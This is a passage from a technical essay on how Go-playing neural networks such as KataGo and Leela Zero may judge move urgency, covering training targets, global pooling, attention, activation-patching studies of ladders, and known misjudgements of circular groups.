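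Wu attributes the benefit of ownership targets to more localized feedback. If a player plays elsewhere, loses the corner and then loses the game, the result alone doesn't show which region the network evaluated incorrectly. With ownership targets, the largest prediction errors are in the corner.

**Opponent's reply.** The network predicts the reply without knowing which move will come first. If self-play chooses move $a$ with probability $q_a$, the best prediction for a reply at $b$ is

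$$\pi^{\text{opp}}_b=\sum_a q_a\,\pi_b(s_a),$$

where $s_a$ is the position after $a$ and $\pi_b(s_a)$ is the share of visits that $b$ receives there. If Black is likely to threaten the corner, most of this probability belongs on the white move that saves it. If Black is likely to make a gote move, it belongs on the biggest move elsewhere. Predicting the reply therefore means judging whether the coming move will need an answer, which is close to the definition of sente. Familiar shapes have standard replies, however, and a set of pattern rules could learn those too. The two explanations come apart only when the standard reply is wrong because something bigger is available elsewhere.

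Tian and Zhu introduced the prediction of future moves with Darkforest, a network they trained on human games to predict a player's next move, the opponent's reply and the player's move after that. They hoped this would make the network focus on a plan. Networks trained to predict two or three moves had win rates 10 to 15 percentage points higher against the Go program Pachi than networks trained to predict one, although they were only slightly better at predicting the next move.

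KataGo does not directly use its reply and ownership predictions when it plays. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes them as used only to speed up training. If the network learns anything about urgency from them, this affects play only through the trunk they share with the policy.

### Marking the last five moves

KataGo's input includes grids that mark the last five moves and five numbers that record which of those moves were passes. Apart from ko restrictions, the best move in Go depends on the stones and whose turn it is, so the order in which the stones were played is only a hint about where the position has just changed. Darkforest had a similar input, a number for each stone that decayed with the stone's age. Tian and Zhu included it to help the network focus on the recent battle.

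The marks could help a network find the region where it needs to reassess urgency. They also allow a shortcut, which is to raise the logits near the last move because replies there are often right. If the marks were moved and every stone stayed where it was, a network that relied on the shortcut would favor moves near the marks' new position. If it judged urgency from the stones, moving the marks should make little difference. Wu's experiments don't distinguish between these cases, because his run without Go-specific inputs kept the move history.

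### What the training runs measured

In Wu's two-day training runs, the complete KataGo program reached an Elo of 1,329. It reached 1,255 without the opponent-reply target and 1,139 without the ownership and score targets. Removing global pooling weakened it about as much as removing the ownership and score targets. Training took about 1.3 times as long to reach the same strength without the opponent-reply target, and 1.65 times as long without the ownership and score targets.

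These are measures of learning efficiency, so they don't show that any of the networks represents urgency. The extra targets give the network more to learn from in each game, which could equally well improve its judgement of captures, life and death, or territory. He also removed ownership and score together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 190-point loss. Reply prediction helped more later in training, as one might expect if it taught a subtle skill, but global pooling and a change to how the search explores also helped more later.

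### Targets added since 2020

The most relevant addition to KataGo came in version 1.16, released in April 2025, which began saving the predicted win rate and score after every move that the search examined in a position. The release also added support for networks with two more policy-head outputs to predict these numbers. If those predictions were accurate, a researcher could estimate $V(m)$ for every move in a single pass, then calculate urgency in points as the difference between the best values inside and outside a region. According to the release notes, nothing used the outputs yet, and no use of them in play has been announced in updates on KataGo's training site through September 2026.

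Training a network to predict the lead is an older idea. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's developer proposed training the network to predict the score difference between the current position and an even one. He expected this to give consistent estimates of the value of passing. KataGo 1.3 then introduced lead estimation. Comparing the lead before and after a pass gives the number of points lost by passing, $K$. In the three-region example, $K$ barely changed when the right decision reversed, so a network could predict the lead very well without computing whether to answer locally.

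Other additions to KataGo have less to do with urgency. In January 2023, the *New Neural Net Architecture!* release began reporting how uncertain the network is about its own win-rate and score predictions. In May, the *Better models and search and training, many improvements* release introduced an "optimistic policy", which is biased towards unexpectedly good moves. This policy may give a surprising tenuki more probability than the search's visits would, so researchers calculating tenuki log-odds have to check which policy output they are using. KataGo began moving its main run to transformers in August 2026, so the argument from its 2020 ownership layers needs rechecking for its newest networks.

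*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) trains an extra policy head on a flattened version of the search's move distribution, raising each probability to the power of one quarter and rescaling. (The paper calls this a temperature of 4, which is unrelated to the temperature of a region.) If the best move has 90% of the visits and another has 0.1%, the ratio between them falls from 900 to about 5.5. In the example of the threatened corner, this target would penalise the network for ranking the moves elsewhere badly even when the corner obviously needs an answer, whereas that ranking has almost no effect on the ordinary policy loss.

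### What the two explanations predict

Suppose the corner stays the same but a large group on the far side of the board comes under attack. Both explanations predict that tenuki becomes more likely. If the network only scores patterns, the logits on the far side rise, and the activations around the corner don't have to change. If it computes urgency, some internal quantity for the corner should fall, because urgency is relative to the best move elsewhere. Such a fall wouldn't prove that the network computes urgency, since it might just be updating its prediction of who will own the corner.

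A general urgency variable and separate pattern scores also differ in whether urgency carries over from one kind of position to another. A threatened corner group, a large endgame move and a ko threat can be equally urgent while looking nothing alike. A general urgency variable should represent them the same way, so a probe trained on corner threats should also work on endgame positions. If the network instead uses separate pattern scores, the probe should fail on shapes that weren't in its training data.

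The two kinds of network should also make different mistakes. A network that estimates urgency with some error should make mistakes mostly when two regions are close in value, whatever their shapes. A network that scores patterns should make them on unusual or misleading shapes, sometimes when the difference in value is large.

A network could also store the value of the next move in each region, in a form that applies to every kind of shape, and compare regions only in the softmax. The stored values would generalize to new shapes, but making a distant region more urgent wouldn't change what the network stores about the corner.

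The best available test of these predictions on KataGo's raw policy comes from endgames made of independent regions. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, took puzzles from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book, generated more positions from them, and used an exact solver to find every correct move. They focused on positions where one move has the best incentive, meaning that it improves its own region by more than any other available move improves its region. They then checked how often a strong KataGo network chose that move without search, and how often it chose any move that preserved the best achievable result:

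| Positions | Best-incentive move | Any optimal move |
|---|---:|---:|
| 345 from one puzzle family | 72.8% | 100% |
| 125 from solved games | 82.4% | 92.6% |

A network that always played the biggest local move would score 100% in both columns. KataGo often played a smaller move that was just as good for the final result. This counts against KataGo ranking moves purely by size, but not against it comparing urgency across the whole board, because two moves that lead to the same final score are equally urgent. Many of these positions have between four and ten winning moves, which makes the high success rates less impressive. On the 22 original puzzles, most of which leave much less room for error, the same network found a correct move only 58.2% of the time.

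Some of the failures look like pattern scoring, but they could also come from small errors in computing urgency. Husna and Müller report that KataGo often prefers a simple capture to a slightly more valuable move in a long corridor of territory. A network that gave captures a high score of their own might do this. But the corridors have very similar values, so a network that computed urgency with small errors could fail in the same places.

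## How a network compares urgency across the whole board

When a large white group on the far side of the board comes under attack, the activations around White's threatened corner can change only if the network carries information about the attack across the board.

The softmax can compare the two places without that. Say the move that saves the corner has a logit of 4 and the best move on the far side has a logit of 2. If these were the only two moves, the saving move would have a probability of 88%. When the attack raises the far move's logit to 6, the saving move's probability drops to 12%, even though nothing around the corner has changed.

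But the softmax can't change how two other moves compare. If the saving move has a logit of 4 and a small endgame move has a logit of 0, the saving move is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely, whatever the logits of moves on the far side. If that ratio falls when the distant group comes under attack, an earlier layer must have carried information about the attack to one of the two moves. An observer can check this from the move probabilities alone. The information might not concern urgency, though, because the attack could also change whether the corner group can escape.

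### Crossing the board layer by layer

The receptive field of an activation is the part of the board that can affect it. A layer of 3 by 3 filters extends the field by one line in every direction, and a layer of 5 by 5 filters extends it by two. The networks in Wu's KataGo paper start with one 5 by 5 layer and have two 3 by 3 layers in each residual block, so the convolutions in a network with $n$ blocks can carry information $2+2n$ lines. Opposite edges of a full-sized board are 18 lines apart, so the convolutions can connect them with 10 blocks, which reach 22 lines, but not with 6, which reach only 14.

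KataGo's *Extra Networks* page similarly warns that a 6-block network posted in April 2025 has too few layers to take in the whole board at once. According to miniosl, a software library for shogi, each block in KataGo's later convolutional networks has four 3 by 3 layers. At that rate, a larger network with 18 blocks can carry information at least 72 lines, or four times across the board.

These are upper limits, and trained networks can fall short of them. Before KataGo, Wu tested network designs on human games and published his notes in *GoNN* under the username lightvector. When he trained networks specifically to spot working ladders, three or four blocks were enough for ladders of about 10 spaces, which is close to the theoretical limit. But near that limit, a network might give a working ladder only a 70% probability, compared with over 95% for easier ones.

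Networks with 5 blocks also missed some distant replies. In one of Wu's test positions, the opponent had ruined one of a group's eyes, and the group needed another eye elsewhere to live. The network found the move when the second eye was close, but not when it was too far away for the convolutions to connect the two. Under Spight's definition, that distant move is an answer rather than a tenuki.

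Wu found two ways to fix such positions, a layer that takes the maximum over each connected chain of stones and filters that sample points two or three lines apart. Neither clearly made the network stronger. A network with one chain layer won 292 of 600 games against a version without it. In a later test, the spaced-out filters added about 20 Elo points, which Wu considered within the random variation between training runs. A network's overall strength may therefore be a poor measure of how well it handles distant parts of the board.

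The network also has to compare the information once it arrives. Between layers, KataGo's convolutional networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This is enough to find the larger of two numbers:

$$\max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

A network could use this to spread the largest urgency value, with each point keeping the larger of its own value and its neighbour's. Crossing the board takes about 18 layers, nearly half of the 41 in a 20-block KataGo trunk. The network also needs layers to calculate the local values beforehand and to use the result afterwards.

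### Global pooling

KataGo's shortcut is global pooling. For each pooled channel $k$, let $g_k(i)$ be its activation at intersection $i$ after a ReLU, and let $b$ be the width of the board. The pooling layer computes three numbers:

$$m_k=\frac{1}{b^2}\sum_i g_k(i),\qquad m'_k=\frac{b-14}{10}\,m_k,\qquad M_k=\max_i g_k(i).$$

These are the channel's mean, the same mean scaled by board width, and its maximum. The scaled mean helps one set of weights work on several board sizes, and on a full-sized board it is simply half the ordinary mean. The network then adds a weighted sum of all these numbers to every point of each receiving channel $j$:

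$$x'_j(i)=x_j(i)+\sum_k\left(A_{jk}\,m_k+B_{jk}\,m'_k+C_{jk}\,M_k\right),$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are learned weights. In the 20-block network, three blocks do this. Each pools 64 channels into 192 numbers and uses them to shift the other 192 channels. The policy head pools another 48 channels before it computes the logits.

The mean is better for quantities that add up over the board, such as territory, and the maximum is better for finding the most urgent spot. If an urgency channel reads 6 at ten points around one group and 0 everywhere else, its mean is only 0.17 but its maximum is 6. KataGo's value head pools only means, with different scalings, which suits predicting quantities like the final score. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess program, also relied on averages in its convolutional networks. Lc0's *Neural network topology* describes a global average in every block,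 which is less convenient for picking out one urgent region.

Pooling in KataGo adds the same amount to a channel at every intersection. Because a ReLU follows, this shift can set the channel to zero at one point and leave it active at another, which can affect the choice between moves. If KataGo instead added the same amount directly to the logits of all moves on the board, the choice between them would not change.

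Here is a toy version with the three regions from earlier. The opponent has just played in B, which has a temperature of 4, and A is in the opposite corner. One channel holds an estimate of each region's temperature, and pooling gives its maximum, $M$. Another channel is active only near the last move and holds B's temperature, $b=4$, at the point of the best reply. Suppose training has produced weights that turn this into

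$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(b+2-M),$$

and the last layer doubles $x'$ to get the reply's logit. To isolate the effect of pooling, keep the logit of the best move in A at 2 and ignore all other moves:

| Temperature of A | Pooled maximum $M$ | Reply channel $x'$ | Reply's logit | Probability of replying in B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 12% |

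The top and bottom rows have the same probabilities as in the softmax example, but here the activation at the reply itself has changed. As A rises from 1 to 6, the reply also loses its advantage over an endgame move with a logit of 0, going from 55 times as likely to equally likely.

A single pooled maximum covers the whole board, including B, so it isn't enough to calculate urgency in full. Whenever B is the hottest region, $M$ equals $b$ and the reply channel stays at 2, whether A has a temperature of 1 or 3.9. The network can choose to answer, but it can't calculate how much it gains by answering. That calculation requires the largest value outside B, which the network could get by pooling a channel that is active only at urgent points away from the last move. A network could learn such a channel because KataGo's input marks the last move.

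### Wu's 16 pooled channels

There is some evidence that a real network learned to pool urgency. In December 2017, Wu added global pooling to the policy head of a small convolutional network that he was training to predict human moves. It pooled 16 channels, taking the average, maximum and standard deviation of each. (He later dropped the standard deviation because it didn't help.) He then displayed each channel's activations on the board, just before pooling, in a variety of positions. lightvector's notes sort them into five groups:

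| Group | Channels | Where they were active |
|---|---:|---|
| Game phase | 4 | One near any stone, one within a wide radius of any stone, one away from strong or settled groups, and one along unfinished borders of territory |
| Recent moves | 5 | Near the last move or the one before it, in five different ways that Wu found hard to understand |
| Ko | 1 | At any ko fight that was worth something |
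| Urgency or weakness | 4 | In regions where a move seemed urgent, for example near weak groups or in contact fights |
| Control | 2 | One in areas the player controlled, and one in areas the opponent controlled |

He wrote that the urgency channels were "presumably used to measure the global temperature and help decide things like tenukis". If he was right, they would serve the same function as the temperature channel in the toy example. The presence of four would also suggest that the network splits urgency into several components instead of storing it as a single number.

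Of the work covered here, this comes closest to observing urgency inside a Go network, but the evidence is thin. Wu assigned the labels by eye. He reported no measure of how often each channel matched its label, and he didn't compare the urgency channels with calculated temperatures. Weak groups and contact fights often need a move, so channels that detected only weakness or contact could have looked like urgency channels. A large endgame move with no weak group nearby would be a better test.

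The network was also tiny, with about 250,000 parameters compared with the nearly 23 million Wu lists for AlphaGo Zero. He later showed some pooled channels from networks roughly ten times larger. One detected territory roughly and correctly treated a dead white group as dead, and another picked out unfinished endgame borders. These match two of the original groups, but neither is an urgency channel.

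Wu didn't change the urgency channels to see how the policy responded, so it's unclear whether they contribute to tenuki. The network may use them for something else, such as choosing between safe and risky moves. The pooling layer may also have led the network to put whole-board information in a few readable channels. A network without pooling might store it differently. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* found, for example, that Leela Zero keeps information about the pass move along the top edge of the board.

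Wu didn't understand why the network pooled so many channels that activate near recent moves. These channels may work in the opposite direction from the toy example. When the opponent's last move makes a local threat that needs an answer, a strong activation around that move could, once pooled, lower the logits of moves everywhere else. The comparison between local and distant moves would then depend on both kinds of channel, so editing only the urgency channels might have a small effect.

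### Ko threats and move history

The evidence for the ko channel is stronger because Wu compared the network's behaviour with and without a ko. Just after a player captured in a ko, the channel was strongly active there and the policy favoured a distant ko threat. When there was no ko, the policy stopped favouring ko threats. In his larger networks, the capture of an important ko also led the policy to favour threats all over the board, including some too far away for the convolutions to reach easily.

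Global pooling is the obvious explanation for those distant effects, but the comparison doesn't prove that the ko channel carried the information, because Wu changed the position rather than the channel itself. Capturing in a ko is also a recent move, so any of the five channels that are active near recent moves could have contributed. Setting the ko channel to zero before pooling would show whether the threats depend on it. Doing the same to the urgency channels would be a first test of Wu's guess about tenuki.

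Another of Wu's comparisons is about tenuki itself. Black had played a slow gote move in the lower left, and the policy favoured an unnecessary white reply there. When Wu set the move-history inputs to zero and left the stones as they were, the policy favoured moves in more urgent areas at the top of the board. The network still worked without the history because he had also left it out of about 5% to 10% of the training positions.

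Wu attributes this to the training games, where the players were mostly good and wouldn't usually play a local move unless it was sente. Because the input marked recent moves, the network could learn to respond to them locally. The example is only one position from a network trained on human games, and self-play might teach KataGo to rely less on the move history. Still, it shows that a network can answer locally partly because of where the opponent just played, even when the stones on the board favour playing elsewhere.

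A player's rank, given to a network as an input, can also shift the balance between local and distant moves. In 2018, Wu trained a network to predict the moves of players of different strengths by giving it their rank. In one position, it predicted that a weak 19-kyu player would most likely connect some stones that were in atari. For the same position, it predicted that a 1-dan amateur was more likely to sacrifice them and complete a local shape, and that a 9-dan player was likely to do the same but might also play elsewhere, in the upper left. Like a pooled value, the rank applied to the whole board, so this is a small demonstration that such a signal can make tenuki more likely.

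### How much pooling helps

Global pooling helps Go networks. In Wu's two-day runs, KataGo reached an Elo of 1,329 with global pooling and 1,153 without it. That 176-point gap means the stronger version would win about 73% of games between the two. Without pooling, KataGo needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength. The run without pooling still used it in the value head and to calculate the logit for passing, so these figures measure only its effect in the trunk and on the moves on the board.

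By the end of those two days, KataGo's main run had moved to a 15-block network, whose convolutions can reach 32 lines. Pooling therefore seems to help even when information could cross the board without it. It may free layers for other calculations, or long chains of convolutions may be hard to train.

Wu had found a smaller gain in 2018, using networks that he trained on games from Leela Zero and ELF, two programs modelled on AlphaGo Zero. He compared one network with pooling against two that had ordinary residual blocks in place of the pooling blocks and no pooling in the policy head:

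| Search per move | Elo with pooling | Elo without pooling |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 simulations | 160 | 107 and 88 |
| 400 simulations | 527 | 450 and 447 |

The gains were between 53 and 79 points. Each rating came from hundreds or thousands of games, so luck in the games accounts for little of the difference. But only one network had pooling, and in other tests Wu found that two networks trained the same way could differ by as much as 74 points. The 2018 result is therefore only modest support on its own, although it agrees with the KataGo runs.

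Where the pooling happens also matters. In a 12-block network that already had pooling in its policy head, Wu replaced two blocks in the trunk with pooling blocks. This lowered the policy loss by 0.02, so the network gave about 2% more probability, on geometric average, to the moves people played. He suggests that a pooled signal in the policy head can only raise or lower the scores of sets of moves that the network has already worked out, while one in the trunk can change how later layers process local shapes. With pooling in the trunk, the network could therefore re-evaluate the corner in light of the attack elsewhere, rather than only adjust the corner's finished score.

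In *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*, Cazenave tested a different kind of pooling, which averages neighbouring points and shrinks the board from 19 by 19 to 10 by 10 and then to 6 by 6. On the smallest grid, opposite corners are five steps apart. His value network with this pooling won 70% of 200 games against a larger network without it, with half a second per move for each side. The smaller network was also much quicker to run, so some of its advantage may have come from searching more positions. Both sides used the same policy network, so the result shows the effect on evaluating positions, not on how a policy compares moves.

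Like the other training runs, these tests don't isolate urgency, because pooling also carries information about kos, the stage of the game and who is ahead. Wu notes that strong players tend to choose simpler moves when they are winning and more complicated ones when they are losing. A network could gain a good deal from pooling just by learning this tendency.

### Attention in KataGo's current networks

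KataGo's newest networks are transformers, which move information around the board by attention. In a standard attention layer, each intersection $i$ computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ from its activations. What it receives from the rest of the board is

$$o_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_l e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}},$$

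where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$. Every intersection can receive information from every other one in a single layer, so distance is no longer a limit.

Attention can also approximate a maximum. Suppose the exponent for each point is $\beta$ times its urgency, and the value it sends is its urgency. On a board with one point at 6, one at 4, one at 1 and the other 358 at 0, the result is about 3.2 when $\beta=1$, because the many points at 0 pull the average down. When $\beta=2$, the result is 5.95, close to the maximum of 6. A network that compares regions this way would therefore need fairly sharp attention.

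Unlike pooling, attention can send different information to different points on the board. A point in the threatened corner could give almost no weight to its own surroundings and receive only the largest urgency value from elsewhere. The network could then subtract that from the corner's own value, a comparison that a single pooled maximum couldn't provide. Attention makes this calculation easy, but training may not produce it, and the comparison could still happen only in the softmax.

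KataGo v1.17.0, released in July 2026, was the first official version to support transformers. The strongest confidently rated network on KataGo's training site is now a transformer, kata1-tf3-b11c768, which has 11 blocks and 768 channels if its name follows KataGo's usual system. According to the September update, training problems are probably holding the transformers back, and the developers are experimenting with fixes, so conclusions about how one of these networks compares regions may not apply to later versions.

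Other Go research has found that attention helps networks relate distant parts of the board. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* introduces ResTNet, which alternates residual blocks with transformer blocks. The change raised the win rate in 19 by 19 Go from 53.6% to 60.9%, and accuracy at recognising ladders from 59% to 80%. The paper also includes attention maps, which show where on the board each point gets its information. Such a map could show that a point in a threatened corner gets information from a distant fight, but not whether that information is about urgency or something else, such as a stone in the path of a ladder.

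Even with attention, a network can misjudge positions that depend on distant stones. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program trained with a vision transformer, a design originally made for images, and estimates that it was just short of superhuman with a very large search. The program was still vulnerable to an attack that exploits groups of stones arranged in a ring, the same attack that works against KataGo's convolutional networks.

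## Causal evidence from Go networks: ladders, passing and misjudged groups

Wu only observed the pooled channels in his small network. In 2023, Haoxing Du changed activations inside Leela Zero, a strong Go network, although she was studying ladders, not urgency.

Du used a version of Leela Zero with 40 residual blocks of 256 channels each and about 47 million parameters. She chose it over KataGo because KataGo's input already marks the stones that a ladder would capture, whereas Leela Zero has to compute this from the stones on the board. She left out the search, so her results concern only the network.

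### Fifty pairs of ladders

In a ladder, the attacker normally chases the defender's stones to the edge of the board and captures them there. A single defending stone in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, lets the defender escape and usually leaves the attacker badly overextended. The attacker should therefore continue the ladder if the path is clear and otherwise play something else.

Du made 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair contain the start of a ladder, with Black attacking and about to move, but only one has a breaker. She varied where the ladder started and where the breaker stood, but used only two starting lengths because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less well.

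On each board she recorded the network's log probability for the move continuing the ladder. It averaged −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%.

She then ran the network on the board without a breaker while replacing some of its activations with those from the other board. Her measure of the effect was

$$E=\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{clear}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}}-\log p_{\text{clear}}},$$

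where "clear" refers to the board without a breaker. If the patch changes nothing, $E$ is 0%. If it lowers the probability as much as a real breaker would, $E$ is 100%. Because the scale is logarithmic, an effect of 50% would reduce the probability from 39.7% to about 11.6%, well below the midpoint between 39.7% and 3.4%.

### One early channel

Du first patched the 256 channels one at a time. The effect was below 1% for 104 of them, so a large part of the network has little to do with ladder breakers, but the other 152 channels are still too many to study individually.

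In a residual network, the output of an early block can reach the policy head directly or through any combination of later blocks. Ordinary patching changes all of these routes at once, so she used path patching, which changes only one. The direct routes from blocks before layer 10 had almost no effect on the ladder move. But the first five layers had a very large effect through later layers, which suggests that they compute something the later layers use.

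Most of that effect passes through a single channel. Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 produced 79.9% of the effect of a real breaker, enough to lower the average probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next best channel, 244, produced 15.7%, which would lower it only to about 27%. The patch to channel 118 replaces 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 blocks produce for one position.

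The channel also responds to the breaker about as early as possible. Information moves at most two lines per block in Leela Zero. On one of Du's example boards, the breaker needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move, and by layer 4 the channel's activations are very different with and without the breaker.

Channel 118 seems to respond to a stone lying in a certain direction, whether or not a ladder is heading that way. When Du removed the ladder by moving one black stone, the policy changed completely but the channel looked almost the same. Other parts of the network must combine the channel's output with information about whether there is a ladder.

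The same could happen in an experiment on urgency. Patching a channel might make the network play elsewhere even if the channel encoded only one factor in urgency, such as a group's number of liberties.

Du also measures the probability of only one move. When the ladder move loses probability, other moves must gain it, but she doesn't report whether those moves are nearby or on the other side of the board. Her experiment therefore shows that the network uses information about ladder breakers to judge a local move, but not that this information makes tenuki more likely.

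### What the ladder study left unexplained

Du could only partly explain how channel 118 gets its information. She found 154 important combinations of layer and channel in the first four layers, but their combined effect was only 31.5%, about 40% of the effect of patching channel 118.

After layer 4, the information spreads widely. Most of the middle layers contribute a little to the final judgement, while some of the late ones make the network less confident in the ladder move when the path is clear. These late layers may be correcting for overconfidence, but Du leaves this open. Tracing the whole circuit would have meant searching 10,240 combinations of layer and channel, which she thought would take too much computation and was unlikely to give an understandable answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes that later researchers have traced circuits that affect the output in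 other games, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

She also studied only ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. Go is the same game when the board is rotated, but Leela Zero's filters don't have that symmetry built in, and the network learned separate mechanisms for the four ladder directions. A follow-up project by Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver H appears to have found a similar early channel for each of the other three. If a network splits something as simple as a ladder breaker by direction, it might also represent urgency differently in the upper left corner than in the lower right.

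A probe can't replace this kind of experiment. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* used probes to predict whether the defender would escape a ladder. They were 59% accurate on a 10-block network without attention and 80% accurate on a 10-block network with it. The test covered 166,500 new ladders and counted uncertain predictions as wrong. The results show that attention made ladder information easier to read from the network, but not that the policy head used that information.

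### Where Leela Zero stores the pass move

Whether to pass depends on the whole board, but Leela Zero has no global pooling, and its trunk stores everything in board-shaped grids. Du examined the policy head's weights and found where the information about passing ends up.

The policy head first combines the 256 channels into two grids of 361 numbers each. It then calculates every logit as a weighted sum of those 722 numbers. Both grids look like maps of good moves, but one is shifted down by a row, which leaves its top row free. The logit for passing comes mostly from that top row.

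The unshifted grid also contributes slightly to the pass logit, and its third row from the bottom counts more than the others. The rules of Go give that row no special role. Du therefore predicted that the network would be more likely to pass in a position with good moves along that row than in the same position rotated.

She made an artificial position and compared four equivalent versions of it. The network gave the corresponding moves almost the same probabilities on all four boards, but the probability of passing was two to three times as high on the board she had predicted. She doesn't give the probabilities, so the absolute difference may be tiny. Still, she predicted from the weights a mistake that a Go player would have no reason to expect.

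Du didn't edit any activations here. The last step didn't require it, because the weights show exactly how the policy head calculates the pass logit. How the earlier layers determine whether passing is good, and how that information gets to the top edge, remains unknown.

The value head also gets whole-board information from a single grid, which it makes by reducing the trunk's output. Points in one checkerboard pattern on this grid count in favour of the player to move, and points in a second checkerboard pattern, one column over, count against her. Du couldn't explain why the network learned this.

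These findings suggest, but don't show, that a network without pooling could store other whole-board quantities away from the stones they describe. If Leela Zero calculates the board's temperature, it might store it along an edge or in a fine pattern across the grid. Du also saw channels that highlight the other edges, but she wasn't sure what they represent. A probe that read only the activations around a threatened corner would miss anything stored elsewhere.

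Averaging a channel over the board could also miss a difference between the two sets of alternating points that form a checkerboard. Suppose the values in one set add up to 10 and those in the other to 4, a difference of +6. If the two totals swap, the difference becomes −6, but the average stays the same.

Passing makes sense only when no remaining move gains anything, so to set the pass logit correctly, the network has to distinguish a temperature near zero from a higher one. But passing is a mistake at temperatures of both 2 and 13, so the network could decide correctly whether to pass without storing temperature precisely enough to help it choose between a corner and a distant group. KataGo may also store temperature differently because it has global pooling.

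### Large circular groups

Strong Go networks quite consistently misjudge urgency when a large group loops around and connects to itself. They often treat the group as safe when it is about to be captured, so they play elsewhere and lose it. The urgency of a reply, $U(R)$, is large and positive, but the networks choose moves as if it were negative.

The networks' other predictions count against another possible explanation, that they leave such a group because they evaluate it as already dead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. In a similar position, a convolutional network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* predicted that the doomed stones would still belong to their owner at the end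 of the game.

In one game from *Adversarial policies in Go*, a December 2023 KataGo network using 512 search visits per move could still have saved its circular group by capturing some of the stones inside it. It misjudged the group and played elsewhere, and the opponent's next move made the loss unavoidable. In other games the decisive mistake is a local move, so misjudging a circular group doesn't always lead to tenuki.

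Frequent local play can hide a network's failure to recognize that a group is in danger. While training their attacking program, the researchers found that an early KataGo checkpoint lost less often than later ones to a version of the attack that targeted large groups in general. After reviewing its games, they suspected that it hadn't detected the danger. It made many simple defensive moves, even when it could have gained more points elsewhere, and some of them happened to save the group. They compared this to human beginners, who often defend because they can't tell whether they need to. A researcher who scored the networks only on how often they answered a threat might conclude that the weaker one was better at judging urgency.

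The circular shape itself affects the network's evaluation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* compares pairs of boards, one with a complete ring and one where changing one or two stones breaks it. The changes don't affect the best moves or the safety of any group, and they alter the score by at most a point. Many KataGo checkpoints still evaluate the two boards in a pair very differently.

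### Wu's explanation

In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu says he thinks the network counts liberties by passing numbers from stone to stone, and that in a ring of stones it counts the same liberties more than once. With 3 by 3 filters, adding up the liberties of a long chain takes many layers.

A simple version would work like this. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and $m_i^{(t)}$ the count that has reached it from one side after $t$ layers. Each stone adds its own liberties to the count it received and passes the total to the next stone:

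$$m_{i+1}^{(t+1)}=m_i^{(t)}+\ell_i.$$

The same happens in the other direction, and each stone finds the total by adding the two incoming counts to its own liberties.

A chain of 20 stones might have three liberties, each next to only one stone. If the chain has two ends, the counts stop growing once they include everything up to each end, and every stone gets the correct total of 3. If the chain is a ring, the counts keep going around. After 40 layers they have gone around twice in each direction and reached 6 each, so every stone gets a total of at least 12. A group three moves from capture then appears to be in no immediate danger.

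To count correctly, the network would have to track which liberties it had already included, and that takes more capacity. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training does little to teach the network this. Small rings around single eyes are far more common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

Wu suspects that networks miscount eyes in the same way, and that this would be easier to study. Two eyes make a group safe whatever surrounds it, so a network that counts one eye twice should treat the group as never needing a defensive move. This matches the false low urgency seen in these games. Extra liberties have a less predictable effect because it depends on the strength of the surrounding groups.

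His main evidence is that the misjudgement disappears when he breaks the ring, even if the stones inside it remain surrounded. He found the same misjudgement in Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another replication of AlphaZero. When he wrote this, he was more than 70% confident that convolutional filters and a shortage of examples were the main cause, but he had not directly confirmed the counting mechanism. Breaking the ring would also remove the misjudgement if the network had instead learned that large surrounding groups are usually safe.

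KataGo's activations offer a partial clue. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that a few channels in layer 26 differ sharply between boards with a complete ring and boards with a broken one. The same channels differ between the original network and one that KataGo's developers trained on circular groups. The contrast is weaker when the ring is actually safe, and it disappears in a control pair where the ring is already broken on both boards.

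These channels may still be a result of the error and not its source, because the original and retrained networks start to differ noticeably several layers earlier. The researchers also didn't patch the channels. If replacing the channels' activations with those from the broken ring made KataGo defend the group, that would show that the misjudgement depends on them, but not that they hold a count of liberties or eyes. To test for such a count, a researcher could add liberties to a ring one at a time and check whether some activation rises by too much with each one.

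### Later tests and attempts to fix the error

No published work from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested the counting mechanism inside a network, but there is now evidence about the role of convolutions. Wu had said he didn't know whether a transformer would have this problem. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a vision-transformer program is vulnerable to the same attack as KataGo. With 65,536 visits per move, the program lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it, and it misjudged circular groups even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

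This rules out convolutions as the only cause. Repeated counting could still be a cause, because a transformer could also combine partial counts over several layers without tracking what it had already included. The result also doesn't affect Wu's point that training games contain few such groups. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays itself may never explore these positions. They allow that a much deeper transformer might avoid the error.

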